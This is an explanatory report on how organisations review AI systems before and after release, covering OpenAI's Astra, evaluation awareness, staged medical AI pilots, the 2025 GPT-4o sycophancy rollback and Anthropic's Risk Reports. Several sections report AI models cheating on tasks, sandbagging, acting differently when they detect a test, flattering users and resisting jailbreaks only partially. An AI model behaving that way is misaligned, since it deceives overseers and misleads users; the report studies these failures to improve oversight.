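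Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit new flaws. Whether it can do so in "many" critical systems is still a judgement, since the announcement describes expert attacks on only two. OpenAI may gain some publicity from calling its model this capable, but the finding also led to delays and extra duties, so there is little reason to suspect exaggeration.

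The designation required safeguards, from development onwards, to stop criminals from using Astra for serious attacks and to detect harmful actions the model took on its own. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests written to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because roughly one in 12 still got through, the company added further filters and monitoring. It judged the safeguards together sufficient for release, with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities initially available only to a small group of testers.

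The two findings came 25 days apart. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have spent those weeks running a Critical model under weaker controls. That is a good argument for acting on "cannot rule out". But a company can also announce its caution and then never finish the investigation. A deadline for settling the question would prevent that, and OpenAI did not announce one in August.

The 2025 framework also has a stricter rule that once a model is Critical, further development must halt until the company has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. OpenAI let some Astra work continue. Perhaps the new controls counted as the missing standard, or perhaps a model that might be Critical does not trigger the rule. The text supports either reading, which is a weakness in a rule meant to stop work.

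### Right once and right every time

A score of 97% can mean that a model always answers the same 97 out of 100 questions correctly, or that it can answer all 100 but gets three wrong in any one run. An ordinary test, with one try per question, cannot distinguish the two.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four that tested the same skill with different names, word order or pictures. Each model answered each question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how likely a model was to answer all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each, which takes 16 right answers.

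This is a demanding standard. Suppose a model gets one question right in five of six tries, an accuracy of 83%. Of the 15 possible sets of four answers, only five are all correct, so the model's consistency score on that question is 33%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency (63.0% versus 92.4%). About four points of that gap came from Opus refusing to answer, which the researchers counted as failure.

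If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had fallen at random, its single-try score of 97.8% would have given it only a 70% chance of 16 right answers out of 16. It did much better because its mistakes clustered on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time. Reviewers can deal with such a weakness by forbidding the affected use, such as counting overlapping objects. The other half came from questions that a model got right only some of the time, and a test that asks each question once can easily miss those.

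The scores do not measure how often a model will fail at a hospital's own work, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions in the groups correctly. But a hospital could easily copy the method by running each past visit through its triage software several times, with slight changes to the wording of the notes, and counting the patients whose rating changed.

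When testing for a dangerous ability, reviewers should ask whether the model ever succeeded and how many tries it had. A nurse needs the right rating every time, but an attacker can ask for the same exploit 50 times and use the one that works.

### Models that notice the test

Running a test more often does not help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute used pre-release tests to study how easily monitors can catch misbehaving models (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). In 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

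A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave exactly as it would have anyway, so the 96% is not the share of results that reviewers should throw out. Anthropic has a figure closer to what they need. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company used tools that inspect a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

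Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models in their study did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, although one would expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching. The tests gave agents long tasks in which they came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test measured did, and a false description moved the score in the opposite direction from a true one.

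*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which one added line told Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Its rate of cheating on that task fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These results seem to contradict the previous point, but the line also hinted at what the test was for, so they may fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation. They come from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

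For Astra, this problem affects some evidence much more than the rest. A working exploit proves ability even if the model knew it was being tested, but good conduct is less convincing in that case. OpenAI gave Astra simulated tasks that tempted it to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but *Path to Astra* does not report how often Astra recognised that it was being tested, which reviewers would want to know.

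A model might also hide an ability by doing badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, testers must find a way around it or use a cautiously high estimate of the model's real ability. To judge conduct, reviewers can compare how an earlier version behaved in tests with how it behaved in use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two. A new candidate has no record in use yet, so reviewers have to assume its gap will resemble the earlier version's.

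### Is the same model with a new prompt a new candidate?

A company can change what a model does without changing the model itself, by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything) or by giving the model new tools, such as a search engine or access to patient records. The engineers might reasonably say they have already tested this model.

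In Busany's scheme, each combination of model, prompt and other settings is a separate version, so changing any of them creates a new candidate. A change that affects behaviour needs new test results as well as a check of the code. OpenAI's framework is more permissive. It requires a new assessment of an existing model when, for example, a significant new feature means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, so a reworded prompt would rarely require one.

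The two approaches are compatible because they serve different purposes. A capability review measures what the model could do for a skilled user. If testers have already tried the model with the best tools available, they learn nothing new by connecting a weaker one. They might learn something from a much better tool, and the Critical threshold for cybersecurity explicitly covers a model working with tools. The support company wants to know how its own assistant will answer customers, which depends on the prompt as much as on the model.

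In a system review, the new combination is therefore a new candidate. Suppose the triage software's prompt tells it to choose the more urgent rating when in doubt, and someone changes this to "avoid unnecessary urgent ratings". The model is the same, but the software may now miss more heart attacks. Smaller edits also deserve some suspicion. Among the 12 best models Kelly and colleagues tested, most groups with any failure had only one failing question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Those changes were to users' questions rather than to system prompts, but they show that a small change can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

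Teams that edit their prompts every day don't need to call a meeting for each edit. For a spelling correction, one named engineer can rerun the locked test, compare the result with limits reviewers have already set, and record the decision in a few minutes. Reviewers should decide in advance which edits qualify for this shorter review, because an engineer in a hurry will tend to think every edit is small. Frequent reruns also bring back the problem of lucky results, so the team will need to replace its locked tickets from time to time and test the incumbent again on the new ones.

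New tools need closer review, especially those that let a system act. If the triage software gains access to blood test results, the hospital can test it again on past visits that include them. A proposal to let the software reorder the queue would have to go back to a design review, even if it scored better on those visits, because the hospital rejected that use at its first meeting.

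## Promotion review, which decides who may use a version

After a version passes its candidate review, named people hold a promotion review to decide who may use it next, for what purpose and under what limits. They can turn down a version with excellent test results if the organisation is not ready for it.

A promotion review may restrict who can use a version because the safeguards are not ready. OpenAI at first gave Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and a better score on the hacking tests would have been a reason for more caution. A review may also restrict use because there are too few staff, as on the hospital's night shift. If the hospital hires two more night nurses, the reviewers can reconsider the restriction without repeating the whole candidate review, though they should check that night patients resemble those in the earlier tests.

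Reviewers also need to know that the organisation can carry out a *rollback*, which means returning users to the previous version. For example, a new version of the triage software might store its ratings in a format that the older one cannot read. If the new version then misrates patients on a Saturday night, the hospital will have to choose between faulty software and no software until an engineer converts the records. The team could find this problem beforehand by switching back once on a quiet day and timing it.

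### From silent use to general release

Organisations usually widen use in steps, because each step exposes problems that the one before it could not.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow use: the system runs on live cases, but nobody acts on its output | Broken data feeds, delays, kinds of case missing from the tests | How people respond to the output | Live results close to the test results, complete logs, trained staff |
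| Pilot: a small, closely supervised group uses it | Confusing screens, extra work, staff who accept every suggestion | Rare harms, and the habits of people who would not volunteer for a pilot | Success criteria met, every known error examined, a rehearsed rollback |
| Limited release: some sites or users have it under normal conditions | Misuse, differences between groups, demand for support | Very rare harms | Steady results in each group, and monitoring that staff can keep up with at full scale |
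| General release: everyone eligible can use it | Rare failures and determined attackers | Slow changes in users or setting | None, because operating reviews take over |

Shadow use works well for the triage software because a hidden rating does not affect what the patient tells the nurse. It works much less well for a chatbot. The hidden version can draft one reply, but the user's next message responds to the current version's reply, so testers never see how the new version would handle a whole conversation. An agent that sends emails or changes files has a similar problem, so its developer has to build a realistic imitation of the systems it would act on.

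A team can skip a step if it has another way to find the same problems. It should not move to the next step just because time has passed. If a pilot becomes a general release after 30 days without reported problems, nobody has checked whether the system worked or hardly anyone used it.

### Three gates for a security team

*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes three gates for an AI that helps security analysts look for intruders. An analyst describes what to look for, and the AI writes a query to search the company's logs. A separate program, called a broker, checks the query against the company's rules and decides whether it may run. The queries only read data, but a carelessly written one can still expose private information, run up a large cloud bill or mislead the analyst.

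| Gate | What it permits | What has to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Offline review of a proof of concept | The architecture, limits on data use, information for analysing threats, and a package that lets others reproduce the work |
| 1 | A shadow-mode pilot | Read-only access, a list of permitted data sources, the broker's rules, analyst training, monitoring, and success criteria for the pilot |
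| 2 | Controlled production use | Pilot results, reports on cost and delay, complete audit records, assigned responsibilities, a process for managing changes, and acceptance of the residual risk |

Gate 0 is closer to a design review, while Gates 1 and 2 are promotion reviews. Few items on the Gate 1 list concern the model's quality. For example, even an AI that wrote perfect queries could not pass until someone had trained the analysts.

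"Shadow mode" here differs from the hospital's silent trial because the analysts see the AI's work and judge how useful it is. The system still takes no automated action on its findings. The company therefore learns more about how people use the AI, but it also runs more risk, since a misleading answer can lead an analyst to investigate the wrong employee. A buyer whose vendor promises a shadow trial should ask who will see the output.

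The paper also lists conditions that stop a promotion:

- access rights that are too broad
- missing audit logs
- a failed scan for passwords and keys left in the code
- any ability to change live systems
- unstable costs
- unresolved privacy concerns
- no way to roll back

Reviewers can check most of these requirements without knowing how well the AI performs, and good pilot results should not make up for failing any of them. A team that has spent six months on a successful pilot will be tempted to ask for approval now and promise to add the missing audit logs next quarter.

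The gates mostly specify what must exist, not how good it must be. "Unstable cost" has no figure, and the pass mark at Gate 2 depends on the success criteria the company wrote for Gate 1. If those criteria require only that analysts find the tool useful, almost any pilot will pass. De La Cruz and colleagues propose a design but do not report a trial of it, and they say that claims about its effect in production need evidence from past incidents, exercises and real pilots. Their lists are a sensible starting point, but there is no evidence yet that companies using them have fewer failures.

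### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has set numerical terms for the staged release of a prescribing AI. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported on 5 October that the state had approved Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne. The service is for adults and excludes severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The AI uses facial images and structured clinical data, and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments.

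For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample each week. The physician can prevent mistakes only in the first stage. In the later stages, the physician can only find a mistake afterward and contact the patient, which is easier to defend for an acne cream than for heart medicine.

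Suppose the physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients. The true error rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a run of 100 cases without an error would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

The same calculation for 500 patients gives:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.006

If an AI makes no errors in 100 cases, there is 95% confidence that it is wrong for fewer than about 3% of patients. After 500 cases without an error, the bound falls to 0.6%. A quick way to estimate the bound is to divide three by the number of error-free cases. An AI that is wrong for one patient in 100 would still have a 37% chance of making no errors in its first 100 cases. If the service grew to 10,000 patients, an error rate of 0.6% would affect 60 of them.

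These bounds assume that the version stays the same, that later patients resemble earlier ones and that physicians notice every error. They are also far weaker for smaller groups. If 20 of the first 100 patients have dark skin, on which acne can look different, a perfect record with those 20 is still consistent with an error rate of up to 14%. Reviewers should also count the AI's original choices, including those that a physician corrected before the patient saw them, because otherwise the first 100 cases would mainly measure the physician's performance.

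A perfect record is unlikely if every disagreement counts as an error. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At exactly 96%, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the chance of no disagreement would be under 2%. But a disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since two good doctors may choose different creams. In slides on an earlier pilot run by the company Doctronic, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. It makes more sense to grade disagreements by the harm they could do, as Doctronic did in its reports to the state.

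Another Utah pilot, in which a chatbot from the company Legion renews some psychiatric prescriptions, has pass marks. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians must agree with more than 98% of the chatbot's decisions on the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Agreement on the next 1,000 must clear 99% before the pilot moves to sampling. Four disagreements in 250 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%, so the larger second group is needed. Nolla's 96% would probably fail Legion's first test, though choosing a first treatment leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than renewing an old one. ASCO AI in Oncology's account of the acne pilot gives the number of patients at each stage but no pass mark, and if there is none, reviewers could accept almost any result when the 100th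 patient arrives.

The weekly sample is a much weaker check. If the AI wrote 400 prescriptions a week and four were wrong, a physician who checked 20 at random would find a mistake in fewer than one week in five. Sampling can show over several months that quality has fallen, but it protects few individual patients.

Doctronic's pilot, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions, shows why the slow start is useful. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the pilot was still in its first phase about three months after it began, with a clinician authorising every request. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. When the state's medical board urged the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill.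 That was reasonable at the time, but the state could not give that answer once the AI was renewing prescriptions by itself.

Nolla's permission is also narrow. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits it to 12 months and to the services in the company's proposal. Any change to the proposal needs written approval signed by all the parties, so good results with creams would not by themselves allow the company to offer pills. The state declines to endorse the technology, and it can relax only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology's report whether the AI counts as a medical device that needs federal review.

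### Use inside the company

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. It needs its own promotion review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments and trains them without an internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order research jobs to stop, which ends the models' output within 35 seconds. For internal deployment, the company tests alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and monitors the model closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misaligned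 behaviour on a large scale.

Moving a version from research to internal use deserves its own decision because the company has to relax the model's isolation. An employee who wants help with a program has to let the model read the code and perhaps change it. Even if the company can stop the model in 35 seconds, it can't take back an email the model has already sent.

Companies have differed on how much outside testing to complete before broad internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers whether outside safety tests had taken place before or after that point. One company said the tests had finished afterwards. Another said outsiders had already tested its model for hacking ability, situational awareness (whether a model understands its own circumstances) and scheming (whether it secretly works against its makers). The company that tested afterwards could still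 use the results to decide on public release, but its staff had already been working with the model.

### A model that only researchers use

A company might give a new model to 40 of its own researchers with no plans to sell it. The researchers might object that this is not a promotion, because they are experts who know the model's faults and can switch it off. They might add that they would never finish an experiment if every one needed a promotion review.

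Researchers who try out a model in an isolated environment and discard its output are testing it, and the results belong in a candidate review. Once they put code it wrote into the company's training software, or let it grade another model's answers, they are relying on it, and that use calls for a promotion review, however few people are involved. Use by 40 researchers may matter more than use by 40,000 customers, because a fault in the code the researchers accept could affect later models that millions of people use.

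The reviewers would need different evidence than they would for a public launch. How well the model refuses requests from criminals matters less when every user is an employee, although an employee's account can be stolen. The reviewers would mainly want to know which systems the model can change, who checks its work, whether monitors can see what it does and how fast someone can stop it. Giving the model to all the company's staff later would be another promotion.

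OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models even if it has no plans to release them. Without such a rule, a company could avoid launch requirements by using its most capable model only for its own research. It would then have no customers to complain about the model, and outsiders might not know it existed.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, a way to settle disputes and rules on conflicts of interest. The pilot is a good partial answer to the problem of secrecy. It would help most if the assessors saw a model before researchers began to rely on it, because withdrawing a model will not remove the code it has already written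 throughout the company's software.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had done well in tests and pleased the people who tried it. The company began to withdraw it four days after the rollout started. The version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. It even supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

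OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the company's decision. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, although people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

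Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests of chat performance, personality, and skills such as mathematics and coding. It checked the model's safety, mainly against deliberate misuse. Experts also spent time talking to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their responses with other users'. The standard tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

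Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, even though the company's written rules for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI's leaders relied on the encouraging numbers rather than the testers' vague warning, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

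The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to judge whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the test. Adding more users to the test would have made the company more confident in the wrong answer without correcting this bias.

The leaders' choice was still easier to criticise afterwards than to avoid at the time. Experts who test every release probably feel uneasy about many that turn out to be harmless, and a company that stopped for each vague complaint would release very little. But instead of launching or abandoning the update, the leaders could have held it for two days while the testers collected conversations in which it behaved worse than the existing version. Some of those conversations would probably have shown the flattery,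 and OpenAI could have turned them into a test.

The rollout was also fast, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI watched early use and feedback, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. If OpenAI had limited the rollout to 5% of users for those first days, about 25 million weekly users would still have been enough to expose the problem, and the other 95% would never have received the flattering version.

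OpenAI promised to change its launch reviews so that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination could block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good and the evidence against the model was hard to measure. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' reports, and release some versions first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

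OpenAI has since widened the range of evidence it collects. Its *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Simulation and internal use could reveal an unpleasant change in personality before release. They would not have settled the disagreement of April 2025, when OpenAI launched despite a warning from its testers. The company's promise to let such warnings block a launch addresses that problem directly. The best evidence that the promise works would be a popular version that OpenAI held back because its testers disliked how it behaved.

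## Operating review, for a system already in use

In an operating review, named people examine how a system has performed in use and decide whether it may continue, and under what limits. Promotion reviewers approve a system for particular users and conditions, and both can change even when the software does not.

Monitoring supplies most of the evidence for operating reviews. A dashboard at the hospital could have shown for years that nurses were overruling the triage software less often, but people had to ask why and decide on refresher training.

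An automatic shutdown is a safeguard rather than a review, because it carries out a decision that people have already made. Suppose the hospital sets the software to switch itself off if more than 5% of a day's ratings lack a blood pressure reading. If the software shuts down months later, someone has to conduct an operating review to find out what happened to the readings and decide whether to switch it back on.

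### Why an unchanged system needs one

Users change as they get used to a system. A nurse who reads every suggestion carefully in the first month may confirm them with one click by the sixth. Patients change too, as they did when the nearby clinic closed. Attackers share new tricks, so a chatbot's filter that stopped every known attack on launch day may stop a smaller share each month. The surrounding software also changes. If an update to the hospital's records system starts sending temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, the triage model will misread them even though nobody has changed the model.

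Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, add that people can put a system to uses its makers never intended. They also describe a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants because its false-alarm rate differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, calibration, meaning that a given score predicts the same chance of reoffending in each group. Both sides could cite the same data, and operating reviewers will have similar arguments unless they use the criteria from the earlier reviews or agree on new ones before looking at the results.

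### What to monitor

In March 2026, NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 87 papers and three workshops. The workshop participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The survey sorts monitoring into six categories and collects the difficulties that people reported in each.

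| Category | Question | What the hospital might measure | Difficulties reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sepsis cases rated urgent | Detecting gradual decline; too few reliable correct answers to compare with |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Outages, delays, frozen data feeds | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and is its output good? | How often nurses overrule it, and how long they look first | Little research on how people and AI influence each other over time |
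| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Attempts to tamper with notes or ratings | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Who has opened patients' records | Complex policies; little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Waiting times across the region, by group of patients | No settled measures of benefit to people |

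Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers. Rao and colleagues say this may mean researchers have neglected the subject. That would be a serious gap for a tool like the triage software, which is safe only if nurses read a low rating before they confirm it.

The shortage of correct answers is hard to fix. If the software gives a man a low rating and he gets tired of waiting, goes home and has a heart attack, he may be taken to another hospital. The first hospital will count him as a patient who left, and its figures won't include the heart attack. Nurses' agreement with the software is a poor substitute for the correct answer, since they may be agreeing out of habit.

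Other difficulties affect all six categories. Workshop participants lacked trusted standards to monitor against, and a single developer or deployer rarely sees the whole system. Logs may contain private information that a company can't legally share. Some customers won't pay for monitoring. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The organisation has to name someone who will look at the anomaly and decide what to do, since better measurement would not solve this problem.

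The survey is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails or establish how often to monitor.

### How long to wait

Reviewing more often does not always catch a decline sooner. Suppose the triage software caught 90% of sepsis cases when the hospital approved it, its true rate has since fallen to 80%, and the department sees 20 cases a month. After one month, reviewers would find, on average, that it had caught 16 cases instead of 18. But software that still caught 90% would catch 16 or fewer in about 13% of months, so the reviewers could reasonably attribute the result to chance.

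After three months, the reviewers would expect 48 cases caught out of 60. If nothing had changed, a result that bad would occur less than 2% of the time, so they would have good reason to act. But by then the software would have missed about six more patients than it should have.

The hospital can lessen this problem by checking for different faults at different intervals. A frozen data feed shows up within minutes and should set off an alarm immediately. A slow decline in accuracy shows up only after enough cases, so a review every three months makes sense. Some participants in the NIST workshops wanted organisations to set a baseline and decide in advance how far a result may drift from it before someone must act or hold a review.

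### Bank models

Banks have one of the longest records of reviewing models in regular use, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, traces US guidance on credit-scoring models back to 1997. The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance on model risk in 2011 and, with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it on 17 April 2026.

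The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), now in force, distinguishes validation from ongoing monitoring. Validators examine a model's design, assumptions, data and results, generally before the bank first uses it. In ongoing monitoring, staff check whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. In both, staff can compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes. If a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default within a year and 5% did, the bank may need to adjust the model or build a new one.

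The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made. Many organisations overlook standing. A junior analyst may spot the extra defaults and explain them clearly, but the model will stay in use if the head of lending can ignore the analyst.

The new guidance sets no fixed interval for validating a bank's models. Timing depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and what data are available. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its earlier guidance did not require annual validation, presumably because some of them thought it did. A flexible interval suits a bank whose loans take years to go bad. It also lets a busy manager put off the review, so a bank that uses one should at least write down the date of the next review.

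The guidance is not binding either. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly, but it covers other AI models. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

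Even without that exclusion, banks could not simply apply their old method to a chatbot. A bank records whether a borrower repays a loan. But a customer who gets bad advice about a mortgage may never find out, so the bank would have to check a sample of conversations to get comparable evidence.

### Three days late in 2024

AI developers have had trouble choosing an interval too. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect in September 2023 and called for evaluations of the company's models every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It lengthened the interval to six months in the same update.

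Anthropic said the extra days had let its teams improve elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability) and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. It also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer. According to the policy's changelog, the three-month interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

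Missing the three-month deadline by three days was a weak reason to double the interval, because a week's grace would have covered the delay. The missing techniques were a better reason, because a poor test can make a dangerous model look safe, and repeating it every three months does not help. Still, the company that missed the deadline also chose the new one, and it judged for itself that the lapse had posed minimal risk.

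### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic has also reviewed the risks of its models together. The latest version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models and actions as of a *coverage date*, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. Version 3.4 introduced the coverage date so that staff would not have to add very recent changes to a report at short notice.

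The report must include every model publicly available on the coverage date. It must also include any model that only Anthropic's staff use if the company has determined by publication that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. The relevant risks are high-stakes misalignment, such as a model sabotaging important work, and the automation of research. Any internal model that does large-scale research entirely by itself must be included automatically.

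For each threat, Anthropic describes the evidence, the safeguards and the residual risk. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It also reviews changes in its safeguards since the previous report and certain decisions to use models internally. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, give final approval and decide on any resulting plans for development or deployment. The process therefore counts as an operating review, and the published report is its record.

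Two kinds of event require an analysis of a single model between reports:

- Anthropic publicly releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The analysis is due at release.
- Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those it has already analysed in public. The analysis is due within 30 days of that determination.

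For an internal model, the 30 days start when the company reaches its determination, not when employees begin using the model. If the company takes two months to reach it, the public may wait three months for the analysis.

### A model released one day after the coverage date

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 30 days between those dates is the longest gap the policy allows.

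Suppose Anthropic had released a model on 16 July. The August report would not have had to cover it, and the next report could come as late as 14 February 2027. The model could be in public use for 213 days (about seven months) before a Risk Report covered it. If Anthropic published the next report after three months instead of six, the wait would be about four months.

The public would still have some information during the seven-month wait for an account of how the model changes the company's overall risk. Anthropic publishes a system card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, with each new model. If it judged the model significantly more capable than earlier ones, it would also have to publish the separate risk analysis at release.

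A model could also be left out of the Risk Reports. If Anthropic released it on 16 July and withdrew it before the next coverage date, neither report would have to include it. The policy could prevent this by requiring each report to cover every model in use at any time since the previous report.

### Should reviews follow the calendar or the releases?

A company could reassess its overall risk whenever it releases a model, instead of on a fixed schedule. The case for a fixed schedule rests on five premises, all open to dispute.

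Operating review starts from the claim that risk depends on everything a company is running at once. A model's system card describes that model, but a thief, a careless employee or a gap in monitoring can affect several models together. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, credits Risk Reports with going beyond system cards by assessing overall risk and explaining why the company decided to proceed. The release of a much more advanced model is a natural time to assess overall risk, since the model is usually the largest change affecting it. That reasoning is less convincing for a minor update that leaves the company's safeguards and staff as they were.

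Risk can rise without a release. Anthropic's August report covered Model 2, an internal model that the company did not plan to release. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the model scored 62.8% on a test of its ability to substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A review triggered only by public releases would not have covered it. Safeguards can also lapse between releases. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months.

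A company should review a model when staff start using it and a safeguard when it fails, without waiting for a scheduled date. Scheduled reviews are still useful because they give people a reason to look for failures nobody has noticed and to correct earlier conclusions. In its August report, for example, Anthropic lowered the safety verdict it had given itself in February, according to The Next Web.

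Supporters of calendar-based review also assume that good assessments take longer than the time between releases. Anthropic (2026) gave the example of biological risk when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

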